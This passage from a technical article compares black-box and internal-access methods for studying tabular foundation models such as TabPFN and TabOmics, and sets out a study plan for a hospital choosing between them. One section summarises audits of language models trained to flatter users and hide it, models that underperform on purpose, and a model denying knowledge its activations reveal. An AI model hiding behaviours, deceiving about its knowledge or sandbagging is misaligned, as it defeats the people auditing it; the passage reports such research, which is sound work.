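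Two suggested reasons for the limits are pretraining on small and medium tables and the increasing computation that attention requires. Heavier computation alone would slow predictions without making them less accurate. TabPFN-Wide, which started from the weights of version 2 and was pretrained further on wide tables, supports the pretraining explanation. The extra pretraining raised the single-pass ROC-AUC from 0.898 to 0.926 on the 46 wide tasks of López-García and colleagues. Some of that gain may come from longer training in general rather than from the wide tables.

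### What requires the weights

An outside user who finds an unwanted behaviour can only work around it by changing D or the wrapper. Removing the behaviour from the network requires changing θ, as in the pretraining of TabPFN-Wide or the fine-tuning that shifted language models' inductive bias.

Finding out which pretraining tables produced a behaviour requires more than the weights. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small tabular network on 5,000 synthetic tasks and used gradients to estimate how much each task contributed to its accuracy on real data. They then retrained it without the top 5%. Mean ROC-AUC on 22 real datasets fell by 0.013, compared with 0.002 (standard deviation 0.004) after removing random tasks. Removing tasks chosen by the similarity of their representations did less harm than removing random ones. So the model may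 not have learned much from a table that resembles the user's data. In practice, only a developer with the pretraining data can run this experiment.

Monitoring a computation as it runs also requires access to activations. But an internal signal can be falsely reassuring. For example, the attention scores of TabPFN-Wide did not show that its predictions had fallen to chance.

Averaging predictions over both class orders makes them exactly symmetric when there are two classes, but averaging over every order of 2,000 columns is infeasible. Sorting the columns by name before each call makes the output independent of the order in which they arrive, but the prediction still depends on the arbitrary sorted order. In TabOmics, for example, this happens because the model adds a fixed random vector to each column position. Making the network treat all positions alike would require changing that part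 of the architecture.

Finally, black-box probing cannot distinguish mechanisms that produce the same outputs on every feasible input. Biloš and colleagues found that the correlation between attention and the similarity of queries to training rows is 0.34 in TabPFN version 2 but below 0.08 in every block of TabICL. They needed the models' activations to measure this.

### Evidence from audits of language models

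Direct comparisons of black-box and internal methods come mainly from audits that search language models for hidden behaviours. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, and not to admit it. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access named the behaviour among its ten guesses in 35.5% of runs. Three black-box tools that used a second model to generate many varied prompts raised this to 51.6–58.0%. Internal tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by more than three points on those with stronger training against confession. Other results favour internal access. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language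 Models* (2025), a model denied knowing the user's gender while its activations pointed strongly to "female". These results bear only loosely on models such as TabPFN, which nobody has trained to hide anything. The benefit of many varied inputs probably carries over, because the same prompting techniques did not help when the investigator had to write each prompt itself. The scores don't show that black-box methods can identify mechanisms, since the investigator had to name a behaviour, not explain how the network produces it.

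### Matching questions to access

The table gives the least access that can normally answer each question.

| Question | Access required |
|---|---|
| How does the complete product respond to a certain kind of training set? | Predictions |
| Has a new version changed that response? | Predictions from both versions |
| How much does one feature or training example matter? | Predictions from repeated refits |
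| Does a behaviour come from the network or the wrapper? | Predictions, with control over the wrapper |
| Do training labels alter one another's influence? | Gradients, or a very large number of predictions |
| At which layer does information get lost? | Activations, and the ability to change them |
| Can the network unlearn a behaviour? | Permission and code to change the weights |
| Which pretraining tasks produced a behaviour? | Pretraining data, gradients and retraining |
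| Is a behaviour typical of the method or peculiar to one checkpoint? | Several separately pretrained networks |

### A study plan for 60 gene-expression samples

Suppose a hospital has 60 tumour samples, 40 of one subtype and 20 of another, with the activity of 2,000 genes measured in each sample. It must choose between TabPFN 3.5 and TabOmics 2.5.

Published scores hardly distinguish TabPFN 3.5 from TabOmics. With eight passes each, their mean ROC-AUCs over the 46 wide tasks were 0.942 and 0.943. The closest match to the hospital's data is a colon cancer dataset with 62 samples and 2,000 genes, where TabPFN 3.5 scored 0.889 and TabOmics 0.873. With so few samples, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.05. The difference between the scores has a smaller error because both models predicted the same samples, but 0.016 could easily be chance. Cross-validation on the hospital's own 60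 samples would have the same problem.

Before running anything, the hospital should write down how it thinks the genes determine the subtype. The subtype might depend on a few marker genes, a large group of correlated genes, or two genes that matter only in combination. TabPFN 3.5 uses at most 768 features per pass, while TabOmics uses all of them. TabOmics should have an advantage when few genes matter, because some TabPFN passes will miss them. It is harder to predict which model will do better when genes matter only in combination. On madelon, a synthetic dataset whose label depends on interactions, TabOmics scored at most 0.898 and TabPFN 3.5 at least 0.968. But if TabPFN's wrapper chooses columns at random, two given genes out of 2,000 appear together in only about 15% of its passes.

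Training sets that pair real expression values with invented labels keep the correlations between genes while making the right answer known. For each probe, the hospital draws 60 patients and 2,000 genes at random from the breast cancer data that López-García and colleagues used, which cover 671 patients. It then scores the patients by one of three rules: the sum of five genes, the average of 200 correlated genes, or the product of two standardised genes. The third of patients with the highest scores form the smaller class. The hospital makes 300 draws per rule, so if a failure never appears under a rule, its rate on data drawn this way is probably at most about 1%.

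The hospital can measure the accuracy for each draw by using 200 other patients from the same dataset as queries. It should also take a few queries and raise the value of one gene step by step to 20 standard deviations above its mean. The TabOmics curve must be flat beyond 10 standard deviations because of its cut-off. TabPFN 3.5's behaviour in that range matters if the laboratory's instruments sometimes produce extreme readings.

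Two reference learners, a logistic regression with an elastic-net penalty and a random forest, show whether either model is worth using. A third, also a logistic regression, is given only the quantity that defines the label, such as the product of the two genes. If even this learner does badly with 60 samples, the hospital should drop the rule because it cannot distinguish the models.

**Controls.** Both models need the same training rows. In *Coarse composition suffices* (2026), a tabular model's lead over an earlier method for classifying peptides fell from 5.57 to 2.86 points once both had the same number of labelled examples. The hospital should also repeat the probes with 700 genes, so that one TabPFN pass can hold them all. Shuffled labels should give an average ROC-AUC of 0.5, and reordering the columns shows how large a difference column order alone can make. At the speeds López-García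 and colleagues measured on similar data, one run of the 900 main probes would take TabOmics under three hours on a single graphics card and TabPFN about 40 minutes.

| Outcome | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| One model leads on the rule the hospital thinks most likely, with 2,000 and with 700 genes | Using that model |
| TabOmics leads with 2,000 genes but not with 700 | Using TabOmics, or TabPFN with more passes or a preselected set of genes |
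| Elastic-net regression matches both | Using the regression, which is easier to explain |
| The models differ by no more than column order does | Choosing by cost, speed or licence |
| The probes favour one model and the hospital's own samples clearly favour the other | No choice yet, as the rules probably do not describe the data |

Before acting on the result, the hospital can refit each model 60 times, leaving out a different one of its 60 patients each time. If omitting any one patient reverses the models' ranking on the real samples, the hospital should disregard that ranking.

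The models' lists of important genes are not a good basis for the choice either. TabOmics's top-100 gene lists from different parts of the same data had an average overlap of only 0.34 (shared genes divided by all genes on either list). Yet logistic regression on its top 50 genes predicted as well as regression on all the genes, so quite different lists can work equally well.

If every learner is close to chance on the hospital's own samples, the data may be at fault. López-García and colleagues saw this on a brain tumour task and checked the files. In four other cancers, patients with similar DNA methylation also tended to have similar gene activity, but in the brain tumour data the two were unrelated. They could not find the cause and excluded the task.
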